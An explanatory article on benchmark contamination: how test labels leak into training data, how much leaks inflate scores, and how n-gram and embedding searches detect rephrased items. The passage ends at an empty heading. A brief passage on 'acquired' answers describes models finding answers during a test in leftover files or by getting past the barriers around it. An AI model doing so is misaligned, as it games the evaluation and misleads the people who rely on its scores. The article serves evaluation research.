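# Protecting the answer labels of AI benchmarks from leaking into training

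## What is a ground-truth label, and how does it reach a training set?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The model answers each question, a program compares its answers with the reference answers, and the score is the share that match. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and people rely on them to choose between models.

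A ground-truth label, or label, is the reference answer to a question. A test item consists of a question, its label, and any passage the model receives with the question, which is called the supplied context. In an invented example, the supplied context is a notice that reads: "The Amsel ferry leaves at 9:40. The crossing takes 85 minutes, and 20 minutes longer in fog." The question asks when the ferry arrives on a foggy day, and the label is 11:25. If whoever wrote the item copied the notice from the harbour's website, that web page is the source context, which the model does not receive during the test. Many items have no supplied context. The form of the label also varies between tests. In a multiple-choice test it is the correct option, and in a programming test it may be a reference program or a set of hidden checks that the submitted code has to pass.

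The ferry item tests whether a model can read a short notice and add times. A model that trained on the item can print 11:25 without adding anything and get the same score as a model that worked out the answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key beforehand. Outsiders who test a language model usually cannot inspect what it trained on, which leaves them worse off than a teacher would be.

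Contamination occurs when training data contains information about test items that raises a model's score by means other than the ability the benchmark measures. It can end a benchmark's usefulness. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard benchmark in model announcements. Eighteen months after its release, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) withdrew support for it, citing leakage into training data and flawed tests.

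### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that a share *p* of a benchmark's items leaked into training. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the clean items and *r* its accuracy on the leaked ones. Then

score = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pr*

On a benchmark of 1,000 items with *a* = 0.60, *p* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.95, the model gets 480 of the 800 clean items and 190 of the 200 leaked ones right, for a score of 0.67. If the leaked items are no easier than the rest, the score without the leak would have been 0.60. The leak adds *p*(*r* − *a*), here 7 points, which puts the model above a rival with no leak and a true accuracy of 0.65. So a leak adds most where the model is weak, and almost nothing where it would have answered correctly anyway.

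Outsiders rarely know the value of *p* in the formula, and even a direct probe gives only a lower bound on it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) probed four public base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They then counted the other test items that the model wrote out in full, with question, options and correct answer, although none of those items were in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science.

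The model's ordinary score on that test was 98.6%. When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced item wrong, the score fell to 14.2%. Those points come from the 14.6% of items that the probe did not catch, so the model got about 97% of them right. If those items did not leak, *a* is 0.97, *r* is 0.99 and the leak hardly mattered. But the probe accepts only exact matches, and it is at least as plausible that it missed leaks in most of those items, in which case the experiment does not measure *a*. Marking leaked items wrong amounts to setting *r* to zero, which gives a lower bound on the score and not an estimate of the model's ability.

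### Three stages at which a model can absorb a label

Developers usually train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a file with the ferry item, the model learns to predict "11:25" after the question, just as it learns to predict the rest of the text. During supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on questions paired with good answers, and the model learns to produce the label itself.

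In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a grading program rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The label can be stored in the grading program and never appear in any text the model processes. It still shapes the model, because the answer 11:25 earns a reward and 11:05 does not. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that leaks in pretraining and reinforcement learning probably have distinct effects, since pretraining rewards likely text and reinforcement learning rewards success. It also notes that a public benchmark can leak at both stages.

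The most direct route is for test items and their labels to be copied into a training set word for word. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports a case in Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. Its reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, together with the solutions. The developers have since fixed the error.

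Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copied puzzles. This is plausible, but they had no version of the model trained without the copies, and practice on other problems may have contributed. If accuracy on the clean half did not change, accuracy on the leaked half rose by about 9 points. The scores also put an upper limit on *r*, because even if every correct answer came from a leaked puzzle, the model solved at most about two-thirds of the leaked puzzles. So a model can train on a label and still fail to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, this happens because a puzzle that the model never solves earns no reward, so its label has little effect on the model.

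Hidden grading rules can leak too. Qin and colleagues gave the model Kimi K3.1 Pro 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents that withholds its grading rules from the model. On 9 of the tasks, the model stated a grading rule that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything its tools had returned. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1 task. A separate probe prompted the model to list its instructions. For a task requiring a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, the model named all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. That case alone is weak evidence, because a musician might guess conventional ranges. The increase from 1 task to 9 between versions is stronger evidence, though an automatic judge produced both counts.

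### What counts as contamination

Much of what leaks does not include the label. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish three kinds of contamination according to what the model trained on:

- **Guideline contamination** involves the instructions that human annotators followed when they wrote the labels. For the ferry item this could be a manual which explains that fog delays count and gives a few solved cases.
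- **Raw text contamination** involves the original text before anyone annotated it, such as the harbour's notice.
- **Annotation contamination** involves the labels themselves.

Annotation contamination of the test items is the worst case, and Sainz and colleagues say it completely invalidates the experiment. Many benchmarks also include a separate labelled training set. A model trained on that set can still be compared fairly with others trained on it, but its developer can no longer claim that it performs the task without examples. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that it had included parts of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data.

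A simpler division is enough for most purposes. Text-only contamination means the model trained on the question or its source text but not on the label, while label contamination means it trained on the question and the label together.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination more narrowly, as any leaked information that signals the correct label of at least one test item. On this definition, knowledge of the guidelines is ordinary familiarity with the task, and training on unlabelled test questions is "transductive learning", an established technique in machine learning. They grant that such training probably improves scores anyway, because it acquaints the model with the subject matter. The dispute is partly about terminology, but the narrower definition picks out the part of the problem that a benchmark's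 maintainer can do most about. The harbour's notice was public before the benchmark existed, whereas the label was public only if the harbour also printed its foggy-day arrival times.

The definition is narrow about what must leak but allows the leak to take many forms. Palavalli and colleagues list several ways a leak can differ from a verbatim copy of the test file. Only some of the items may leak, or they may be scattered among unrelated documents. The passage may be missing, leaving only the question and answer. Someone may have paraphrased the question or put the answer before it. A quiz site may have made the question multiple choice by adding three wrong arrival times. Each of these versions still reveals the correct answer, 11:25. A list of labels without their questions is a borderline case, because a reference summary from a summarisation test is useful on its own but "11:25" is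 not.

Test items can leak into training data in reworded form. A rephrased sample is a paraphrase, translation or restyled copy of a test item that keeps its meaning and answer. A semantic duplicate is a training example that uses different words but teaches a model what it needs to solve the item, such as a puzzle about a bus with the same departure time, journey time and delay as the original. Decontamination, which searches training data for test items and removes any matches, tends to miss both kinds because the usual searches compare strings of text.

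### From the test file to the training set

The best-documented route begins when a maintainer uploads a test file in plain text. A web crawler collects the file, and a developer trains on the crawl. Sainz and colleagues recount several early cases. C4, a web corpus used to train a number of language models, contained test items from several benchmarks, collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI tried to filter benchmarks out of GPT-3's training data, but a bug in the filter let several through. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, and OpenAI gave up testing the model on it.

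A model trained on a test file can reproduce parts of it. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises with reference solutions, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". Qin and colleagues recovered 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K from this model, compared with 9.1% and 0.8% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Preserved order and typing errors are very hard to explain unless the model trained on the file or a faithful copy of it, but they are not evidence of how the file entered the training set.

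Exact matches still need careful interpretation. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, pairs sentences that differ in a single word. All four models in the study reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, probably because a model given one sentence of a pair in its prompt can construct the other.

Deleting the original file does not undo a leak, because other people will have copied it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes new benchmarks spreading quickly across repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, which makes it difficult for developers to exclude them reliably. The paper bases this argument more on how the web works than on a count of copies, but it is hard to dispute. Some maintainers add a unique random string, called a canary string, to their files so that developers can filter out copies or trace them. This does not work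 for copies that omit the string.

Research papers also leak items. Evaluators often put a few solved examples before a question to show the model what form its answer should take. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that papers, repositories and online demonstrations display these examples in plain text, and that later papers reuse them, so the same few examples recur across the web. They treat such examples as compromised and advise against reusing them. Test items leak in the same way when someone quotes them as illustrations. For example, the appendix of *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* prints several test items from OpenBookQA and GSM8K with their answers.

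Synthetic data is a less visible route. Developers now fine-tune many models on text that other models wrote. If the model writing the text has trained on the ferry item, it may reproduce the item, or a close variant with a different ship, in text that looks new. Sainz and colleagues worried about this in 2023, when developers were building small open models to imitate ChatGPT, which could already recite parts of popular benchmarks. They also noted that crowd workers hired to write data by hand had begun to use language models, so data described as "human-written" may include model output.

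Finally, a developer can inherit a leak by building on another model. Jacovi and colleagues propose treating a model as contaminated if it learned from a contaminated model's outputs, started from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or combines it with other models. This may seem too strict, since enough clean training might remove the leak's effects.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, using four small models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They continued each model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens, once with clean data and once with five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, mixed into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped when the models saw the test items, but by the end of the run the advantage over the clean model had shrunk to almost nothing. The researchers then applied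 fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to both versions, using data that contained no test items, and the gap reappeared in nearly every case.

So a developer could take a contaminated base model, find no sign of an advantage, do everything properly from then on and still publish an inflated score. The models were small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. Even so, the result gives the inheritance rule experimental support. It also means the findings about ERNIE matter outside Baidu, because researchers build on public base models.

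Testing a model can itself create a leak, since items sent to a provider's servers may end up in later training data.

### Five types of leak, and what stops each

Angulo and colleagues classify leaks by which remedy fails to stop them, so a maintainer who has already taken one precaution can look up which leaks are still possible. They start with the held-out set, a set of test items that the maintainer does not publish.

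| Type | What the leaked information concerns | What closes it | Remedy it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, in any wording | Holding the item out; decontamination | None |
| Derivative | The document from which the author wrote the item | Tracking sources; items that combine several sources | Holding the item out |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Items about matters still unresolved when training ended | Tracking sources |
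| Distributional | A pattern that the item shares with many others | Altered or freshly generated versions of items | Writing new items after training ended |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model obtains during the test | Isolating the test environment; reviewing logs | Every remedy applied to training data |

A leak is direct if holding the item out would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not. If a translation of the ferry item reached the training data, the leak is direct. If the model trained on the harbour's own page, which lists arrival times in fog, the leak is derivative, because keeping the item secret would not have prevented it. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark written from published case reports, which any web crawl may contain.

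A temporal leak affects items that ask for a prediction, such as working out from older evidence which gene causes a disease. If the model's training data runs past the gene's discovery, the model only needs to remember the answer. In a distributional leak, the model learns a pattern shared by many items rather than a particular item or event. For example, a model trained on thousands of timetable puzzles built on one template may learn the template and then fail when someone adds an irrelevant sentence about the price of a ticket. The model finds acquired answers while the test is running, in files left in the test environment, on the web or by getting past the barriers around the test. Because these answers don't pass through training, definitions of contamination that refer only to training data leave them out.

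According to Angulo and colleagues, a held-out set prevents only direct leaks. For derivative and temporal leaks, this follows almost from the definitions. For distributional leaks, there is some experimental evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark, and accuracy rose as much on the other half as on the half it had trained on. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles brought no such gain. The claim needs a small qualification for acquired answers, because a model that searches the web cannot find items that nobody has put there. Holding items out therefore blocks one way of acquiring answers but not the others.

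It is less clear how well the scheme works when other people use it. Two outside coders used it to judge what 41 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports disclosed. Their median agreement per question was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because they rarely found anything to record for several of the types. Of the 38 documents that remained after exclusions, 5% fully reported a control against direct leaks, and none addressed all five types. For now, the scheme looks more useful as a checklist for maintainers than as a tool for grading other people's reports.

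### Accident and intent

Contamination is accidental when test items reach the training data unintentionally, through a crawl, a faulty filter or a careless merge of datasets. It is deliberate when a developer trains on test items, or on material made from them, to raise the score. Both kinds can leave the same traces. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the contamination they studied likely accidental, and the Olmo team's openness supports this view, since a developer who had cheated would be unlikely to publish the evidence. It is difficult to say which kind occurred with ERNIE, because a sloppy crawl and a decision to include the test files could both produce a model that recites HumanEval in order.

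Some practices also fall between accident and cheating. A developer can deliberately write ten thousand timetable puzzles in the style of the ferry item, or tune a model to the answer format that a grader expects, without using any test items. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from "benchleaking", in which the test items themselves enter the training data. Whether benchmaxxing is contamination depends on the definition. Palavalli and colleagues would say no, while Angulo and colleagues might well record a distributional leak.

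Jacovi and colleagues base their advice to maintainers on three assumptions. The first is that a model inherits contamination from its ancestors. The second is that a test item counts as leaked if a crawler could have reached it or a provider could have trained on it. The third is that developers value clean test data and will not try to cheat.

Presuming that a benchmark item is contaminated is a precaution, and would be a poor estimate of whether it is. OpenBookQA has been public since 2018, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did not reproduce a single complete item from it, though it may still have trained on some. The argument for the precaution is that a maintainer who wrongly discards an item only has to replace it, whereas an item wrongly trusted can spoil every comparison that relies on it, and outsiders can seldom check whether it is contaminated.

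The assumption that developers are sincere is harder to defend for the whole industry. Jacovi and colleagues reason that developers want to prove the value of their work, and that leaks come mainly from scarce resources and conflicting business interests. But as Sainz and colleagues observe, the income of a company that sells access to a model depends closely on how well the model performs, and such a company has little reason to look hard for leaks that raise its scores. The assumption also limits what the resulting advice can achieve. A password-protected archive with the password printed beside it will stop a crawler but not a developer who wants the labels, and Jacovi and colleagues explicitly leave defences against such developers to others.

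## How much does a leaked label raise a score?

A leak adds *p*(*r* − *a*) to a score, where *p* is the share of test items that leaked, *r* is the model's accuracy on those items, and *a* is its accuracy on clean ones. Researchers can measure this increase by training one copy of a model with the test items and one without, then comparing their scores. They can also train one copy on only the questions and another on the questions with their labels, to see which part of the item raises the score.

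### Questions with and without their labels

In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on eight open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five classification tasks, each with two to four possible labels. In three of them, the model classifies tweets by emotion, irony or the writer's stance on a topic. The other two are MRPC, where it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and RTE, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

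Training on test items can raise a score in two ways. The model may remember the labels, or it may learn the task, for instance what the annotators counted as irony. Zhao and colleagues therefore used two measures of overestimation, both in points of F1, an accuracy measure that here gives each answer option equal weight:

δ₁ = score after training on the test set − score without training

δ₂ = score after training on the training and test sets − score after training on the training set alone

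The first measure, δ₁, combines the gain from memorizing leaked labels with the gain from learning the task. For δ₂, both models have already learned the task from the training set, so the difference between them comes mainly from the leak. For Llama3-8B on irony detection, δ₁ was 30.1 points and δ₂ was 7.1. Most of δ₁ therefore probably reflects learning the task, although δ₂ may also be smaller because a model that has already learned the task has less room to improve.

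The table gives each model's average over the five tasks.

| Model | δ₁, label leaked | δ₂, label leaked | δ₁, text only | δ₂, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 18.95 | 6.84 | −1.88 | −0.93 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.16 | 7.07 | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 25.17 | 7.70 | −2.76 | −2.01 |
| Mistral-12B | 26.50 | 8.86 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Yi1.5-6B | 23.51 | 7.69 | −0.70 | 1.03 |
| Yi1.5-9B | 25.22 | 10.65 | −0.85 | −0.62 |
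| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.01 | 4.74 | −0.35 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.45 | 7.19 | −0.28 | −0.55 |

Leaking the labels raised δ₂ by 7.6 points on average, while leaking the text alone lowered it by half a point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that leaking only the text does not inflate scores.

The negative averages come almost entirely from RTE, which has only 277 test items and on which Ministral-8B lost 15 points. On the other four tasks, 63 of the 64 text-only differences are within one point of zero. But the text-only and labelled runs used different learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model. The text-only rate was ten times higher for RTE and ten times lower for the other four tasks. A very high rate can damage a model, which may explain the losses on RTE, and a low rate makes the leaked text less likely to have an effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence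 that leaked labels inflate scores, but weaker evidence that leaked questions don't.

CoreEval is mainly a method for refreshing old benchmarks. A language model rewrites each item around recent news and keeps its label. With refreshed items, the average δ₂ for leaked labels was 0.4 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.5 to 2.4 for items that had only been reworded. Models that had not trained on any of these items also scored lower on the refreshed versions. Zhao and colleagues suspect earlier contamination, but the new items may simply be harder.

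They also cite *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) as agreeing with their text-only result. It tested models as released, without deliberately leaking anything to them. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, Llama 2 70B scored 7.3 points higher on items whose question and label had both leaked, and 6.2 points higher across all kinds of leak. The 1.1-point difference is in the expected direction but too small to add much evidence.

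### What earlier experiments found

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested leaks of input texts alone separately from leaks that included labels. They trained three versions of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They added no test items to the training data for the first version, the input texts of the test items for the second, and the texts followed by the evaluation prompt and the label for the third. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

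On SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia, the score was 9.1 without a leak, 9.8 when the text leaked and 11.5 when the label leaked too. On a news summarisation test, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 24.8 to 26.8 with the text and 28.8 with both. The text alone produced about a third of the total gain on SQuAD and half of it on summarisation, which is more than CoreEval would suggest. This may be because a small model with little training benefits from almost any relevant text, whereas the models in CoreEval had already trained on a lot of it.

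The exception was SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Accuracy was 48.3% without a leak, 54.9% when the text leaked and 51.0% when the label leaked. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the prompts and labels added noise to very short texts. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, did not separate questions from labels, but their experiments indicate how large the effect can get. They continued the training of four models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters in four settings:

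- **MMLU training set:** labelled practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
- **All training sets:** the practice questions of every benchmark in the study.
- **All training sets with test prompts:** the same material, along with the instructions and solved examples that accompany each test question.
- **Everything:** the same material again, along with the test items and their labels.

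Only the fourth setting leaks test items. Llama 2 7B began at 43.0% on MMLU and scored 51.6%, 52.2%, 56.0% and 96.3% in the four settings. Practice questions and familiar prompts added 13 points, and the test items added another 40. In the fourth setting, phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 75.1%, while a clean model fifty times its size scored 64.5%.

The same leak helped far less on GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution instead of picking an option. Llama 2 7B rose from 13.0% to 37.6%, and phi-1.5 fell from 28.5% to 22.8% even though it had trained on the test items. Memorising which of four options is correct is much easier than reproducing a worked solution without error.

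### The pairing matters more than the answer

In machine translation, the question is a source sentence and the label is a reference translation. Either can leak without the other, so translation is well suited to testing whether a label does harm on its own. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) first removed the test examples that already appeared largely intact in the training data, about 10% of the total. They then pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and branched off contaminated versions from intermediate checkpoints. These versions trained on the test's source sentences alone, its translations alone, or both together in the test's format.

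BLEU measures a translation's overlap with the reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Leaking source sentences together with their reference translations raised BLEU scores by up to 30 points in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller one. Leaking only the sources or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

Good translations are also useful training material, so some of the gain could have been real. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the same models on the following year's test set, which had not leaked. After paired leaks, the average improvement was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the new one, but after one-sided leaks, the improvements on the two tests hardly differed.

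A label does little without its question, but publishing the two in separate files isn't necessarily safe. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted source sentences and their translations into the training data as separate, unformatted examples, scores rose more than with the translations alone, though less than with prompted pairs. The extra rise was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models are better at connecting the two.

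Palavalli and colleagues tested several of the altered forms in their taxonomy on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They continued its pretraining on altered test items, then fine-tuned it on an ordinary training set. For each form, they also ran a control using items of the same kind that were not in the test. If the control does equally well, the benefit comes from practice with that kind of item, not from the leak.

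On the summarisation dataset SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues, the ROUGE-L overlap score was 25.8 without extra pretraining, 26.4 after pretraining on the control items and 27.0 after pretraining on exact copies of the test items. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Pretraining on reference summaries without their articles did not help, and it lowered the score on the news dataset XSum from 19.8 to 18.2.

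In question answering, the leak itself mattered more. Models trained on exact copies, copies scattered among other documents, or copies with machine-written answers all tended to score higher than their controls. The format of the leaked items also had an effect. Turning SQuAD questions into multiple choice reduced the leak's effect without eliminating it, while deleting the wrong options from a multiple-choice test produced one of the most effective leaks. Models gained most when the leaked item looked like the question they were later asked.

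### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Leaked labels usually raise a score more when they are repeated in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy stayed near the clean baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped close to the maximum at about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data, far more than a typical web crawl would contain.

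A leak can make a model better at predicting the reference solutions before it affects accuracy. After training on a single leaked copy, almost all of Schaeffer and colleagues' models predicted those solutions better than clean training could ever achieve, according to a curve fitted to the clean models. But they solved hardly any more problems than the clean models did.

More leaked copies do not always raise a score further. Jiang and colleagues found that scores on several tests rose up to about 10 copies and then fell, and by 20 copies some were below the clean model's score, though they note that this pattern doesn't hold for every dataset. In the translation experiments, the average gain from paired leaks kept growing up to 100 copies, while extra copies of only one side of the pair made little difference.

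Larger models tend to gain more from a leak. In the translation experiments, paired leaks inflated the larger model's scores 2.5 times as much as the smaller one's, on average. In CoreEval, δ₂ was 4.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2 for Qwen2.5-14B. The trend may not continue up to the leading commercial models, which are much larger than these. Larger models remember more, but they also answer more items correctly without a leak, so their scores have less room to rise.

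**The timing of the leak** matters because training usually makes smaller adjustments towards the end. When Kocyigit and colleagues leaked 100 copies of the German–English test early in pretraining, the score rose by about 70 BLEU points at first, but only about 40 of those points remained after 100,000 more steps. A late leak raised the score less at first but left a larger gain at the end of training. Spreading the copies evenly through training raised the final score most, and this is also the most realistic case, since developers normally shuffle their data.

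**Later training** can make a model forget a leak. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) measured this by retraining models with leaked benchmark questions, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with labels from seven benchmarks. In the repeat, further training removed much of the leak's effect. But items inserted 144 times still gave a statistically significant advantage after additional training on five times the compute-optimal amount of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that training on fresh data weakened the leak's effect.

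Forgetting is not always permanent. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the advantage can return after clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also raised them on related tests that had not leaked, so some of its gain may be real ability. The effect was stronger in larger models.

By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the MATH training set made models better at predicting the test set's solutions if they had already been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and worse if they had been trained on more, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. Their models were much smaller, and they measured prediction error instead of accuracy, so the two results may not conflict.

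**Test settings** also affect how much a leaked label raises a score, at least for long answers. Evaluators can set a "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in Schaeffer and colleagues' most contaminated models, and by a factor of about 2 in lightly contaminated ones. One stray token can make a model depart from a memorised solution, and longer solutions give more chances for this to happen.

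### Estimating the effect without retraining

Nobody pretrains a large commercial model a second time just to see what a leak was worth. Developers who can search their training data use a cheaper measure, the estimated performance gain, which Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define as

estimated performance gain = score on all items − score on clean items

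Suppose a search flags 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. The model correctly answers 320 of the flagged items and 360 of the 600 clean ones. Its overall score is 68% and its clean score is 60%, so the estimated gain is 8 points. This equals *p*(*r* − *a*), with *p* = 0.4, *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.6, provided the search found exactly the leaked items and they are no easier than the others.

Neither condition is safe to assume. If the flagged items are easier, the measure shows a gain even without a leak. If the search misses leaked items, they raise the "clean" score, and the measure understates the gain. Jiang and colleagues showed the second problem in a model that had trained on every SQuAD test item and its label. A standard overlap method still split the items into "clean" and "dirty" groups, on which the model scored 9.9 and 10.2. A developer who saw only those two scores might conclude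 that the leak was harmless.

Meta used the measure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta flagged an item when a large enough share of its tokens belonged to runs of eight tokens that also occurred in the pretraining data. For each benchmark, it chose the cut-off for this share that gave the largest significant gain. On HellaSwag, it flagged 85% of the items and estimated a gain of 14 to 15 points, depending on model size. On Natural Questions, it flagged 52% but estimated a gain of only 0.8 to 1.6 points. On SQuAD and MATH, it flagged many items at low cut-offs but found no gain.

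Meta's developers say that contamination may not help on SQuAD and MATH, or that runs of eight tokens may be too short to identify real leaks. Singh and colleagues' work supports the view that the matching was at fault, but not that longer runs would fix it. They found that mathematics problems share stock phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of", which produce matches without any leak. When they kept the eight-token minimum but counted only the longest match in each item, they found significant gains on MATH for three of the seven models they tested. They found none with the three methods that add up shorter matches, as Meta's did. Meta's estimate of zero gain on MATH is therefore weak evidence that leaks there are harmless.

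Another likely reason, in SQuAD's case, is that token overlap does not distinguish a leaked passage from a leaked label. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is standard training data, so an item can show high overlap even if its question and label never leaked. The controlled experiments suggest that leaking the passage alone would add little to the score.

Large estimates can also be unreliable. Meta flagged 95% of the items in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as contaminated and estimated that this raised its largest model's score by 41 points. That estimate depends on how the model did on the other 5%, which may be unusually hard.

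### Why guard the labels first, and where this stops working

A maintainer who can protect only one part of a test item should protect the label. In most of the experiments that separated the two, training on questions with their labels raised scores more than training on the questions alone, often by a wide margin. Questions are also harder to keep secret, because people quote them and many come from public documents. Leaderboards that publish their questions but withhold the labels rely on leaked questions raising scores less when the labels are missing.

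The protection is weaker when the text contains the answer. A leaked copy of the ferry notice does not include the answer, 11:25, but the answers in SQuAD are phrases from the passage, and a web page that states a fact may directly answer a question about it.

The larger problem is that a developer who has the questions can write the labels. Anyone can work out the ferry's arrival time in a few seconds, and a language model can do the same for thousands of items. In Palavalli and colleagues' leak with machine-written answers, GPT-3.5, by now an old model, matched SQuAD's official answers exactly 75% of the time, and training on its answers raised scores almost as much as training on the official ones.

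A developer may also accidentally turn text-only contamination into label contamination by collecting questions from the web and having a strong model answer them to make training data. Withholding labels therefore protects a benchmark best when correct answers are hard to produce, for example because they require a specialist's work or a new measurement. The number of such questions shrinks as models improve.

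## Why do rephrased labels slip through, and can they be caught?

The usual decontamination searches compare strings of text, so they can miss a label when the test item has been rephrased. Searches that compare meaning catch many more of these items, but they take more computation, and whoever runs one has to decide how closely a training example may resemble a test item before it counts as a leak.

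### Matching runs of words

The standard check is n-gram overlap, which looks for runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens that appear in both the test and the training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on a pretraining dataset in 36 languages, describes a typical version. A program converts each test item to a standard form and indexes every run of 8 to 13 tokens in it. It then scans the training data for the same runs and removes the matching text. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words with GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters with GPT-4. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), n-gram matching dominates in practice because it is simple and works on very large datasets.

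*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints a GSM8K problem next to a paraphrase of it. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and the paraphrase begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". In both, Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the label is $18. The original has 52 words, and none of its 43 ten-word runs appears in the paraphrase. The longest runs the two texts share are four words long ("muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market"), and the longest shared string has about 25 characters, half of what the GPT-4 check requires.

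A check for shared four-word runs would catch this pair, but it would also flag every other text containing "at the farmers' market". Even long runs produce false alarms. Yang and colleagues give an example of two algebra questions that concern different theorems but have the same four answer options, from "True, True" to "False, True", and the options alone are enough for a match. With each false alarm, the developer throws away useful training data. The method fails altogether on translated items, which may share only names and numbers with the original.

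### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is

cosine similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

where **u** · **v** multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and |**u**| is the length of **u**. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in exactly the same direction score 1. The check embeds every test item and every training example, computes the similarity of each pair, and flags the pairs above a threshold.

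The duck-egg paraphrase should score high, since both texts are about the same ducks, muffins and market. But GSM8K is mostly short stories about people counting, sharing and selling things. A problem about a man who sells 20 hens' eggs at $3 each would also score fairly high, even though its answer wouldn't help solve Janet's. The threshold has to separate these two kinds of pair, and Yang and colleagues found that the right value depends on the subject. In MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses rephrased questions in sociology. A threshold of 0.4 produces many false alarms in abstract algebra, because questions in that subject all resemble one another.

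### Training on a rephrased test set

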